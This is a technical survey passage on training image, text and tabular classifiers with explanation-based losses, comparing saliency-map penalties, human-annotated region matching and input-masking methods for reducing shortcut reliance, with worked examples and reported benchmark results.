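The grey squares, source tags and skin patches all occupy pixels that contain no useful information. Rieger and colleagues instead gave each digit class in MNIST its own colour and inverted the colours in the test images, so that every pixel of a digit shows both the misleading colour and part of the useful shape. An ordinary network got 0.2% of the test images right, far below the 10% expected from random guessing, and the gradient penalty did not change this.

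With CDEP, Rieger and colleagues penalised the contribution of single pixels taken alone, rather than that of a marked region, because one pixel can reveal a colour but not a shape. This is an ingenious way to describe the shortcut, but accuracy reached only 31%, and converting the images to greyscale would have removed the problem entirely. Shao and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own method, which has no way to specify that colour is irrelevant.

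In tables of personal data, several columns can contain the information behind a shortcut. Rieger and colleagues trained networks to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the ordinary network wrongly recommended jail for 47% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Hiding the race column hardly changed these rates (44% and 23%), because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. Penalising the network's use of that column could at best have the same effect as hiding it. Rieger and colleagues instead used CDEP to make the network rely more on race and its interactions with other features, and the rates fell to 39% and 20% with no loss of accuracy.

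In speech, a property such as speaking rate belongs to the whole recording, so no mask can isolate it. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), a study of systems that grade learners' spoken English, notes that penalties on gradients and on influence functions need the shortcut to be an explicit input to the model. It proposes a separate training penalty for shortcuts that are only implicit in the input.

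## Matching saliency maps to regions marked by people

A penalty on regions marked irrelevant lets the network use everything else, including shortcuts that nobody has noticed. If a person outlines the relevant region instead, training can discourage saliency everywhere outside the outline and reward it inside. The losses that do this differ mainly in what they require inside the outline. This difference matters because the outline is often a rectangle that contains background as well as the object.

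### Four losses for the same box

*Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRADIA, which trains a network on Grad-CAM maps that people have corrected. An annotator checks whether the network classified a photograph correctly, then judges whether the saliency map is reasonable. A reasonable map shows enough to recognise the class and doesn't highlight objects that merely tend to appear with it. People redraw the unreasonable maps, and fine-tuning then adds a loss that pulls the network's maps towards the redrawn ones.

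GRADIA was tested on telling men from women in 5,000 photographs, a task in which a network can rely on objects such as bicycles or kitchenware rather than the person. Fine-tuning on misclassified photographs alone, without the explanation loss, gave the worst maps. The best maps came from applying the loss to both the misclassified photographs and those with unreasonable maps. When training images were scarce, GRADIA also improved predictions more than editing the maps of an Attention Branch Network did.

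Rao and colleagues compared GRADIA's loss with three others. Let $S_p$ be the saliency of pixel $p$ for a correct class, $\hat S_p$ the same value divided by the largest absolute value in the map, and $\hat S^+_p$ the positive part divided by its own maximum. $M_p$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, $P$ is the number of pixels in the image and $|M|$ the number in the box. The losses are

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \big|M_p - \hat S^+_p\big|, \qquad L_{\text{PPCE}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_p M_p \log \hat S^+_p$$

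$$L_{\text{RRR*}} = \sum_p (1-M_p)\,\hat S_p^2, \qquad L_{\text{Energy}} = -\frac{\sum_p M_p S^+_p}{\sum_p S^+_p}$$

The L1 loss comes from GRADIA, and RES, a later method for imprecise masks, also uses it. It is lowest when every pixel inside the box has maximum saliency and every pixel outside has none. Per-pixel cross-entropy (PPCE), from Shen and colleagues, also favours maximum saliency inside the box but has no term for pixels outside it. RRR* extends the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues to any differentiable explainer and penalises saliency only outside the box. Rao and colleagues proposed the Energy loss. It is the negative of the energy pointing game score, so minimising it maximises the share of positive saliency that falls inside the box.

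The network can't lower any of the four losses by shrinking all its saliency scores by the same factor. Only RRR* takes into account negative saliency, which marks evidence against a class, such as water in a photograph counting against "landbird".

### An image with four pixels

Suppose an image has four pixels, a box covers the first three, and the fourth contains a shortcut. The table gives the losses for four possible saliency maps.

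| Positive saliency of pixels 1 to 4 | RRR* | L1 | Cross-entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.24 | −0.5 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.42 | unbounded | −1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the first map, the shortcut has the highest score. Dividing by the maximum gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, so the L1 loss is $(0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1)/4 = 0.75$. In the second map, the shortcut matters as much as any other pixel, yet the cross-entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, because the loss ignores pixels outside the box.

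The third map is what a developer would usually want. The network ignores the shortcut and relies on two pixels of the object, perhaps because the third pixel in the box shows only sky. RRR* and Energy both give this map their best score. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the third pixel's saliency approaches zero. The L1 loss is 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 for the flat map that uses the shortcut. Cross-entropy and L1 both penalize saliency that doesn't fill the box, and L1 can favor a map that fills it even if the network relies partly on a shortcut.

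The derivatives of the Energy loss show why it doesn't require this. If the positive saliency adds up to $I$ inside the box and $O$ outside, adding a little saliency to a pixel in the box raises the share inside at a rate of $O/(I+O)^2$. The rate is the same for every pixel in the box, so the loss doesn't favor any of them. The rate falls to zero when no positive saliency is left outside. In the first map, $I$ and $O$ are both 0.5, so adding a little saliency to any of the first three pixels raises the share at a rate of 0.5, and adding it to the fourth lowers the share at the same rate.

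### Ranking regions as people do

These losses compare a graded map with a mask of zeros and ones. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) required only that the network rank regions by importance in the same order as people do. They worked on visual question answering, where a network answers questions about images and can often guess the answer from the question alone. When asked what colour the bananas are, for example, it may answer "yellow" even if the bananas in the picture are green.

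The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a blurred image and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. The network works with a set of candidate regions from an object detector. For each region, HINT compares the average human attention inside the region, $E_{\text{in}}$, with the average outside, $E_{\text{out}}$:

$$s_r = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

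With averages of 0.6 and 0.2, the region's score is 0.75. The network's own importance score $\alpha_r$ is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. The procedure then finds every pair in which people rank region $r$ above region $r'$ but the network has them the other way round, and it minimises

$$\sum_{(r',\,r)} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{pred}}$$

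If each pixel in the four-pixel image is a region and the three in the box are equally important, the first map has a ranking loss of $0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.0$, because the shortcut outranks all three. The flat map has a ranking loss of zero. HINT is more lenient than RRR* or Energy because it penalizes a shortcut only when the shortcut outranks a region that people consider more important.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the method on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. With human maps for 6% of the training data, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7%. It also rose slightly on the standard dataset, from 62.9% to 63.4%. Applying the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights instead of the gradient scores had no effect on VQA-CP (39.4%). The researchers also removed regions one at a time and measured how the output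 changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient scores but only 0.10 with the attention weights, which probably explains why the loss helped only when applied to the gradient scores.

Accuracy improved mainly on yes-or-no questions, where it rose from 45.2% to 67.3%. It fell from 12.0% to 10.6% on questions with a number as the answer and rose by only about three points on the rest. The network's importance scores also remained far from the human ones, with the rank correlation rising from −0.09 to 0.18. Such a small change in the maps does not easily explain a gain of 22 points on one type of question, and later control tests give reason to doubt that the human regions caused it.

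### Which loss improves which measure

Rao and colleagues ran their comparison on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of everyday photographs in which an image can have several labels. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added the explanation loss during fine-tuning. Producing a saliency map for every label in an image would take a lot of computation, so at each step they picked one label per image at random and applied the loss only to that label's map.

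They used three versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They explained the ordinary version by multiplying each input value by its gradient. The second, an X-DNN, has a structure that allows integrated gradients to be computed exactly in a single backward pass. The third, a B-cos network, computes its output as a weighted sum of the input values, with weights $W(x)$ that depend on the image. Each pixel's contribution is a term in that sum, so the explanation comes directly from the network's calculation.

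A stronger explanation loss usually improves the maps but lowers accuracy, so no single network is best. Rao and colleagues therefore trained each combination at three strengths and kept every saved version that no other version beat on F1, energy pointing game (EPG) and intersection over union (IoU) together. At a given F1, the Energy loss gave the highest EPG and L1 generally gave the highest IoU. Both results are expected, because the Energy loss directly optimizes EPG and L1 favors maps that fill the box, which increases their overlap with it.

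A more informative test used the exact object outlines available for some VOC images. The Energy loss concentrated a larger share of the saliency within the box on the object itself than L1 did. The L1 maps spread over the whole box, including the background in its corners, as expected from the four-pixel example. Cross-entropy changed the maps very little.

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, found a similar pattern in photographs of 200 bird species. They applied three losses directly to class activation maps. The energy-type loss put the largest share of saliency inside the box (86.6%, against 78.8% without guidance). The best fit to the box's outline came from a cross-entropy with terms for both sides of it,

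$$-\frac{1}{2P}\sum_p\left[\frac{M_p}{m}\log \tilde S_p + \frac{1-M_p}{1-m}\log\big(1-\tilde S_p\big)\right]$$

where $m$ is the share of cells inside the box and $\tilde S_p$ is the saliency after a sigmoid function has squeezed it between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$ and $1-m$ gives the two sides equal total weight even when the bird is small. Unlike PPCE, this loss penalises saliency on a shortcut outside the box. It raised the localisation score, which measures how well a box drawn around the bright part of the map matches the true one, from 0.584 to 0.769. It also lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 73.7%, whereas the energy-type loss left accuracy almost unchanged.

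### Where in the network to apply the loss

Grad-CAM maps come from the last convolutional layer, but an explainer can score the input pixels or any layer in between. Rao and colleagues found that guidance at the last layer improved EPG and IoU for every network they tried. Guidance at the input worked far better for the B-cos network than for the others. With the Energy loss, the B-cos network reached an EPG of 71.7 at an F1 of 79.4%. The ordinary network's best EPG was 55.8 at an F1 of 69.0%, and the X-DNN's was 62.3 at 68.9%, so both also lost more accuracy than the B-cos network. Rao and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, because the input-level maps of ordinary networks are speckled and hard to move into a box by training with a loss.

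A loss at the input is also slower, because each map needs a backward pass through the entire network. Training a B-cos network was about 1.7 times as fast with guidance at an intermediate layer as with guidance at the input, and its input-level maps improved nearly as much.

### The cost in accuracy

On VOC and COCO, better maps usually came with a lower F1. The test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so context that helped in training still helps. If most bicycles have riders, a person in the picture is useful evidence for a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car, but a guided network can't use that evidence.

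Some X-DNNs were exceptions, gaining 7.2 percentage points in EPG and 1.4 in F1, or 11.9 in IoU and 1.4 in F1. These were selected from many saved versions, so they show that a gain in both measures is possible, not that a developer should expect one.

### Few boxes and loose boxes

Drawing boxes takes much less work than tracing objects, and Rao and colleagues tested how many boxes are needed. With boxes on 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs), EPG rose by up to 23.0 points while F1 fell by 0.3. IoU gained only 1.4 points, with a 2.5-point drop in F1. With boxes on 10% of the images, the results were close to those with full annotation. The loss needs a larger weight when few images have boxes, so the researchers increased it.

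They also enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%. The Energy loss gave nearly the same results at every size, while the results with L1 became steadily worse as the boxes grew. With a larger box, the Energy loss only leaves saliency unpenalised over a slightly larger area, but L1 pushes the model to spread saliency across the added background.

### Birds on the wrong background

To test whether guided networks stop using a shortcut, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, because VOC has no planted shortcut. Waterbirds-100 is a set of artificial images of birds pasted onto landscapes. In the training images, landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds always on water. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. The researchers put boxes on 1% of the training images and chose the final networks using validation images that contained the same shortcut, as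 a developer without special test data would have to.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four runs for guided networks and two runs for unguided networks.

| Network and guidance | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, none | 43.4 | 37.2 | 68.7 |
| B-cos, Energy at the input | 56.1 | 40.4 | 71.2 |
| B-cos, L1 at the input | 51.1 | 37.0 | 69.5 |
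| Ordinary, none | 53.7 | 39.6 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary, Energy at the input | 47.9 | 42.4 | 71.2 |
| Ordinary, Energy at the last layer | 60.7 | 56.1 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary, L1 at the last layer | 55.4 | 57.1 | 77.8 |

Rao and colleagues report waterbirds on land as the worst group. The B-cos network's accuracy on this group rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with Energy and to 51.1% with L1. But the network did even worse on landbirds on water, where Energy added only about three points and L1 added nothing. Accuracy there stayed below 50% after guidance, which, with two classes, means that the network still followed the background more often than the bird.

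The ordinary network with guidance at the last layer had the best results, although its maps are the coarsest. With guidance at the input, the same network did worse on waterbirds on land than it did without guidance. The B-cos network had the best input-level maps on VOC, so a network whose maps respond well to guidance may not be the one in which guidance most reduces reliance on a shortcut.

Rao and colleagues also reversed the task. They trained the networks to recognise the background and used the area outside the box as the relevant region. Since bird and background always match in training, the two tasks have the same training labels and differ only in which side of the box counts as relevant. For the B-cos network, the Energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 56.6% to 62.8%. The same loss can therefore steer a network towards the bird or the landscape, but only partly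 in either case.

### Relevance maps of vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to combine them. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, guided large pretrained networks of this type with an explainer that uses both attention weights and gradients. For each layer, it multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

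$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

The matrix $R$ starts with each position relevant only to itself, and the second formula updates it layer by layer. After the final update, the row for the token used for classification gives the relevance of each patch. Even a large attention weight adds nothing to this map if it has no effect on the class score.

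The training loss has three terms. One pushes relevance in the background towards 0, and another pushes relevance on the object towards 1. The third increases the network's confidence in the class it already predicts, so that training doesn't harm its ability to classify. The object term has a much smaller weight than the background term (0.3 against 2) because it pushes relevance to be equal everywhere on the object, and Chefer and colleagues wanted the network to be able to rely more on some parts than others.

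They fine-tuned seven networks on 1,500 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, three from each of 500 classes. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 points on ordinary ImageNet test images, but rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that mislead classifiers, and by 5.0 on ObjectNet, which shows objects against varied backgrounds and from varied angles. Accuracy on these harder sets rose about as much for classes outside the 500, so the networks had learned something more general than where to find particular objects. Outlines from an automatic method worked equally well.

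The table shows what each part contributes in a base-sized network, in percent correct.

| Version | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5 | 16.0 | 35.1 |
| All three parts | 80.3 | 24.1 | 42.2 |
| Without the background part | 81.5 | 19.1 | 39.7 |
| Without the object part | 80.2 | 24.1 | 41.8 |
| Without the confidence part | 77.8 | 17.9 | 37.6 |
| Input-gradient penalty instead | 81.9 | 18.9 | 38.1 |

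Leaving out the object part makes almost no difference to these scores, so most of the benefit comes from discouraging use of the background. The confidence part serves as a safeguard, but it can also improve accuracy. When Chefer and colleagues replaced it with ordinary training on the correct labels, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 24.1% to 21.5%. In a second network, DeiT, leaving out the confidence part did little harm, so its importance depends on the model.

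The effect also varied considerably between classes. Chefer and colleagues think this is because some objects are easy to recognise on their own while others are hard to recognise without their surroundings. Suppressing the background helps when grass makes a network mistake a lemon for a golf ball, but it removes real evidence when people also recognise the object mainly by its setting. An average over 1,000 classes hides drops in accuracy on individual classes, so a developer who cares about particular classes needs to check them separately.

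### Learning from graded human maps

People recognise an animal largely by its face and a shovel by its blade, but boxes and outlines treat all parts of an object alike. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) trained networks on graded maps, in which a pixel's importance is the probability that a person clicked on it. The maps cover 196,499 ImageNet photographs and came from ClickMe, an online game in which players revealed parts of a photograph until a neural network recognised the object.

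They first compared 84 existing networks with these maps, using input gradients as the explainer. They scored each network by the rank correlation between its maps and the human maps, divided by the correlation between two halves of the players, which was 0.66. The best network scored 38%, and among the most accurate networks the score fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate one, with 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%. People tend to click near the centre, so a single average map is a useful baseline, and only 42 of the 84 networks beat it.

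To bring the networks closer to people, Fel and colleagues added the loss

$$\sum_i \Big\lVert \big(z(\mathcal P_i(S))\big)^+ - \big(z(\mathcal P_i(H))\big)^+ \Big\rVert_2$$

where $S$ is the network's saliency map and $H$ the human one. $\mathcal P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$-th of several sizes, so that the two can agree on the rough location even where the details differ. The function $z$ subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the plus sign discards everything below average. For the first map in the four-pixel example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.17, so the four values become 0.30, 0, 0 and 1.51. The loss therefore compares only the parts that stand out, and it never asks a network to fill a region evenly.

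The vision transformer changed most. Its score rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, equivalent to the plain correlation rising from about 0.19 to 0.48, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. This is a rare case of agreement and accuracy on familiar data improving together, but part of the accuracy gain may come from the training recipe rather than the human maps. Fel and colleagues checked that the recipe without the maps reproduced published results for two convolutional networks, but they report no such check for the transformer.

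In a second experiment, which didn't depend on saliency maps, people and networks classified photographs by whether they contained an animal, with only a fraction of the most important pixels visible. As more pixels appeared, the trained transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, while the ordinary transformer needed more of the image. The loss had not trained this behaviour directly, so the result suggests that training changed more than the transformer's saliency maps.

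### Maps that improve while predictions stay the same

In many experiments, guidance strongly changes the saliency maps but hardly affects the predictions. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) trained four networks on medical images with boxes, at several strengths of guidance. Even the lowest strength raised the measure of saliency inside the boxes from 0.140 to 0.553 in one network and from 0.052 to 0.433 in another. F1 over all labels varied by only about 0.02 to 0.04 across strengths. Dembinsky and colleagues also found that small guidance weights were enough to shift the maps and that larger ones added little.

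However, more saliency inside the boxes did not always mean that the maps reached more of the boxes. In one network, they reached slightly fewer at some strengths. If a scan has three marked lesions, a network can put all its saliency on the largest one and still have a high share inside the boxes. The Energy loss also allows this because it treats all the boxes for a class as one region. A doctor, though, may need the map to show every lesion.

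Training on a loss computed from the saliency map may change only the map, so Liang and colleagues kept saliency maps out of the training loss. They added a small gate to a ResNet-50 that gives each cell of the last feature map a value between 0 and 1, multiplies the cell's features by it, and passes the result to the classifier. They used the boxes to supervise only the gate, and computed Grad-CAM from the features before the gate. The localisation score rose from 0.584 to 0.715, and accuracy did not change.

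Most of this gain (up to 0.683) remained when the classifier ignored the gate and used the original features. When the earlier layers were frozen, the score reached only 0.597. The boxes had therefore changed the features that the classifier uses. Boxes taken from other images still gave 0.619, about a quarter of the full gain, presumably because most birds are of similar size and near the centre. On Swin-T, a transformer, the apparent gain disappeared when the researchers excluded the gate's gradient from the Grad-CAM calculation. The better map there came from the gate itself, so the same procedure can improve a map for different reasons in different networks.

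### Coarse maps and unsuitable layers

For an image 224 pixels wide, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A small crack in a bottle may fill only part of one cell, so a loss on this map cannot separate the crack from the surrounding glass. Evidence from outside a cell's square can also influence the cell, as with penalties on a late layer.

Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, computed a simple saliency map for photographs of glass bottles by averaging the activations in the last convolutional layer and scaling the result to between 0 and 1. The map uses no gradients, so training needs no second derivatives. For defective bottles with an outlined defect, the loss was the squared difference between the map and the mask, plus half of (1 − their cosine similarity). For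 sound bottles, the loss penalised any activation.

Across 85 trained networks, guidance improved these activation maps significantly in four of eight comparisons. The measure was the chance that a defective pixel scores higher than a sound one, and for ResNet-50 it rose from 0.464, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.550. Classification did not change significantly for any network. Grad-CAM maps of the same networks improved significantly only for ResNet-50, so in the other networks most of the gain appeared only in the kind of map that the loss had trained. Each run had only 9 to 12 defective images for measuring localisation, so small effects were hard to detect.

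The loss had no effect on one modern network, ConvNeXt, although the network's Grad-CAM maps located defects better (0.877) than those of any other convolutional network in the study. Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues suspect that the cause is the layer they chose. In ConvNeXt, the last convolution processes each feature map separately. The loss measures the average over all of these maps, which is nearly flat and so contains little information about where the defect is.

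## Masking or altering the input during training

A loss on a saliency map can change the map and little else about the network. An alternative is to alter the input and leave the explainer out of the loss. For example, the training procedure can cover the caption in a horse photograph, run the altered photograph through the network and penalise a wrong answer. This tests reliance on the caption directly, and it needs extra passes through the network but no second derivatives. Methods range from adding a few altered examples to the training data to using classifiers that receive only a selected passage of the text.

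### Counterexamples that keep the label

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) describes Teso and Kersting's method CAIPI, which builds on active learning, where an algorithm selects the examples that a person labels. For each selected example, CAIPI also shows the model's prediction and an explanation of it. The person gives the correct label and marks the set $C$ of components that the explanation wrongly shows as relevant. For each marked component, CAIPI makes $c$ copies of the example with that component changed and the label kept, and adds all $c|C|$ copies to the training data. For example, if the person marks "Tuesday" and the director's name in the explanation for a film review, and $c$ is 5, CAIPI adds ten new reviews. For images, the copies have random content in the irrelevant regions, as *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists'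 feedback* (2023) explains.

Counterexamples work with any classifier, because nothing has to be differentiable. But a person can correct only what the explanation shows, so a shortcut that the explainer misses stays in the data.

A region filled with random noise also keeps its shape and position. Suppose only horse photographs have captions, so only they get copies with a rectangle of noise in the lower left corner. The noise then predicts "horse" as reliably as the caption did, and the network can fit every copy without using the animal. Putting the same rectangles into cow photographs would remove this clue. Removing it is harder when the mask follows an object's outline, because the outline alone may show what the object is.

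### Sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance

Counterexamples change the irrelevant parts and keep the same label. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) also constrain what the network does when the relevant parts are missing. Their visual question answering networks receive an image as a set of boxes from an object detector, each described by a list of numbers. They hide a box by replacing all its numbers with −1.

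Let $x_e$ be the image with only the boxes that people marked as important, $x_u$ the image with only the others, and $x_{e \cup u'}$ the important boxes plus a random selection of the others. The three terms are

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x_e),\, y\big), \qquad L_{\text{unc}} = \text{KL}\big(U,\, f(x_u)\big), \qquad L_{\text{inv}} = \text{KL}\big(f(x_e),\, f(x_{e \cup u'})\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $U$ gives every possible answer the same probability. Suppose the question is what colour the ball is, and the image shows a ball, a table and a lamp. The sufficiency term asks for the right colour from the ball alone. The uncertainty term asks for no preference among answers when only the table and lamp are visible. The invariance term asks that adding the lamp to the ball leave the answer unchanged.

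The table shows results on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks. The first column gives accuracy on complete images, with a different mix of question types from the training data. The last column gives the network's average confidence, which should be low, when given only unimportant boxes.

| Added to ordinary training | Accuracy, shifted questions | Accuracy, important boxes only | Confidence, unimportant boxes only |
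|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.8 | 48.8 | 55.2 |
| Sufficiency with randomly chosen boxes | 39.1 | 73.6 | 60.9 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 76.9 | 81.4 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Invariance | 35.9 | 72.5 | 76.3 |
| Matching the saliency map to the human one | 41.6 | 61.2 | 64.2 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 76.7 | 43.6 |

With the uncertainty term alone, the network's predictions became uncertain when the important boxes were hidden, as intended, but also when only those boxes were visible. The network had apparently learned to give uncertain predictions for any image with hidden boxes. With the sufficiency term alone, its predictions were confident even when nothing relevant was visible. Only the two terms together force the network to distinguish the two kinds of masked image by their content.

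Hiding random boxes gave more than half the gain of hiding boxes that people considered unimportant, so part of the benefit comes from practice with incomplete images. The human marks still matter, because the full method scored 33.3 with random marks, which is lower than ordinary training. The invariance term did not help, and Ying and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on saliency in unimportant boxes. The final method therefore has two terms that alter the input and two that act on the saliency map. Matching the map gave the largest gain of any single term. On two datasets of natural photographs, the full method added 2.5 to 3 points on shifted questions.

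The choice of filler also affects accuracy. With the sufficiency and map-matching terms together, validation accuracy was 70.7% when hidden boxes contained −1s, 68.6% when they contained zeros and 46.1% when the hidden numbers were shuffled. The 2.1-point gap between −1s and zeros is larger than the 1.5 points that the full method gained on familiar questions. None of these fillers resembles a real object, a problem that also affects deletion tests of faithfulness.

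Good behaviour on masked images was also a poor guide to accuracy on shifted questions. Across many trained networks, accuracy on familiar questions correlated at 0.863 with accuracy on shifted ones, and adding measures of sufficiency, invariance and uncertainty as predictors did not raise the correlation (0.852). Agreement between the network's saliency maps and human ones was associated with correct answers only when the network's maps were also faithful. Among the most faithful maps, the network answered correctly about 90% of the time when its map was closest to the human one and about 12.5% of the time when it was furthest away.

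### Robustness to any change in the irrelevant region

Heo and colleagues require the network to give the right label whatever the irrelevant region contains, within limits. With $m$ equal to 1 at irrelevant features and 0 elsewhere, they minimise

$$\sum_n \Big[\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n),\, y_n\big)\Big]$$

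where $\ell$ is the prediction loss and $\kappa$ is the largest change allowed to any single value. The second term looks for the change to the marked features that does the most damage.

A gradient penalty misses that $\tanh(10x)$ depends on its input at $x = 1$, but a search with $\kappa = 2$ reaches $x = -1$, where the output has flipped. A wide enough range also solves the problem of the noise rectangle, because the permitted changes then include one that turns the caption into plain grass, and the network must still answer "horse" with no rectangle to recognise. For Gaussian processes, Heo and colleagues proved that the largest gap between inputs that training has covered limits the remaining influence of a marked feature. A better search therefore reduces that influence without making the whole model smoother.

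Nobody can find the exact maximum in a realistic network, so they tried three approximations. The simplest adds random noise to the marked features and averages the loss. In the two-weight model from the section on gradient penalties, noise with variance $\sigma^2$ on the shortcut adds $\sigma^2 w_2^2$ to the average squared error, which is exactly the gradient penalty. The two approaches therefore differ only when the model is nonlinear.

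The second approximation follows the gradient of the loss for seven steps to find a damaging change, as in adversarial training, but it may miss the most damaging one.

The third method calculates guaranteed limits on each unit's output. If a unit computes $2a + 3b$, where $a$ is a marked feature that can range from −1 to 1 and $b$ is fixed at 2, its output must lie between 4 and 8. The method carries these intervals through all the layers. If the correct class ends with a score between 2 and 5 and another class with one between 1 and 3, training compares the correct class's lowest score, 2, with the other's highest, 3, and counts an error, even if no single image produces both values. The intervals tend to widen with every layer, so Heo and colleagues recommend this version only for small networks.

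They tested the methods on four datasets. The first is a harder variant of Decoy MNIST, in which the misleading part fills half the image. The second and third are the beet leaves with the gel background and the skin images with coloured patches. The fourth is a set of about 600 ImageNet photographs from six classes, with the irrelevant regions marked. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the first three. The groups are the classes for the digits and leaves, and combinations of diagnosis and patch for the skin images.

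| Training | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Search for the worst change | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Guaranteed limits | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Limits and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Heo and colleagues added noise to the irrelevant regions of the ImageNet test photographs. On these images, training with both the search and the gradient penalty gave 93.8% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the search alone, 87.5% for ordinary training and 82.2% for the gradient penalty alone.

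On the decoy digits, neither approach worked well alone, but the combinations nearly solved the problem. Gradient measurements suggest that the penalty reduced the influence of the decoy, while the robust training preserved the influence of the digit. The gradient penalty had made the network insensitive to everything. The typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but that was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit. With guaranteed limits, the gradient on the decoy was far larger (6.7) but only a twentieth of the gradient on the digit.

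Robust training works poorly when many features are irrelevant, as in these images. Suppose $D$ marked pixels each equal the target exactly, while the one legitimate feature equals it with a small error of variance $1/K$. After training with noise of variance 1 on the marked pixels, the legitimate feature has a weight of $K/(D+K)$. With $K = 10$, this weight is 0.91 for one marked pixel but 0.09 for a hundred. Because the noise differs from pixel to pixel, averaging over many marked pixels largely cancels it, and the network can again use their average as a reliable shortcut.

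These results somewhat overstate how well the methods work. For the decoy digits, Heo and colleagues chose settings using validation images with misleading decoys, which a developer unaware of the shortcut would not have. For the leaves, they replaced the background with an average colour. When they added very strong noise to the background instead, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% with ordinary training, 34.8% with the gradient penalty and 50.8% with the search and the penalty combined, compared with 50% for guessing between the two classes.

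On the skin images, the search combined with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign images without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%. The ordinary network could treat the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer, and without that shortcut it misses more cancers. The networks still used the patches after training. When the researchers painted over the patches in benign images, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after training with the search alone, and from 98.5% to 81.6% after training with guaranteed limits. Both figures varied widely between runs.

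On the skin images, training with the search took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training, and 7.0 times as long when the gradient penalty was added. Training with guaranteed limits took 2.2 times as long, about the same as training with the gradient penalty alone.

### Hiding what the network ignores

All these methods need a human mask. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, take the mask from the network's own input gradients. For every batch of training examples, the procedure

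1. computes the gradient of the output with respect to each input feature and ranks the features;
2. replaces the $k$ features with the lowest gradients, using random values from the normal range for images, or a neighbouring high-gradient word for text;
3. runs the altered input $\tilde{x}$ through the network and updates the parameters to reduce

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

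The second term is small when the network gives nearly the same probabilities with and without the low-gradient features. In effect, it trains the network for sufficiency, since the high-gradient features alone should support the answer. The maps become sparser and less speckled. On film reviews, the maps' comprehensiveness rose from 0.200 to 0.240. On a small image dataset, training needed about the same number of epochs, but each epoch took 75 seconds instead of 24, and memory use doubled.

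Ismail and colleagues aim for clearer saliency maps, but their method could strengthen a network's reliance on a shortcut. If a network recognises horses by the caption, the caption has high gradients and most of the horse has low ones. The procedure would then scramble the horse and train the network to give the same answer. The loss does not distinguish irrelevant features from those the network has failed to learn.

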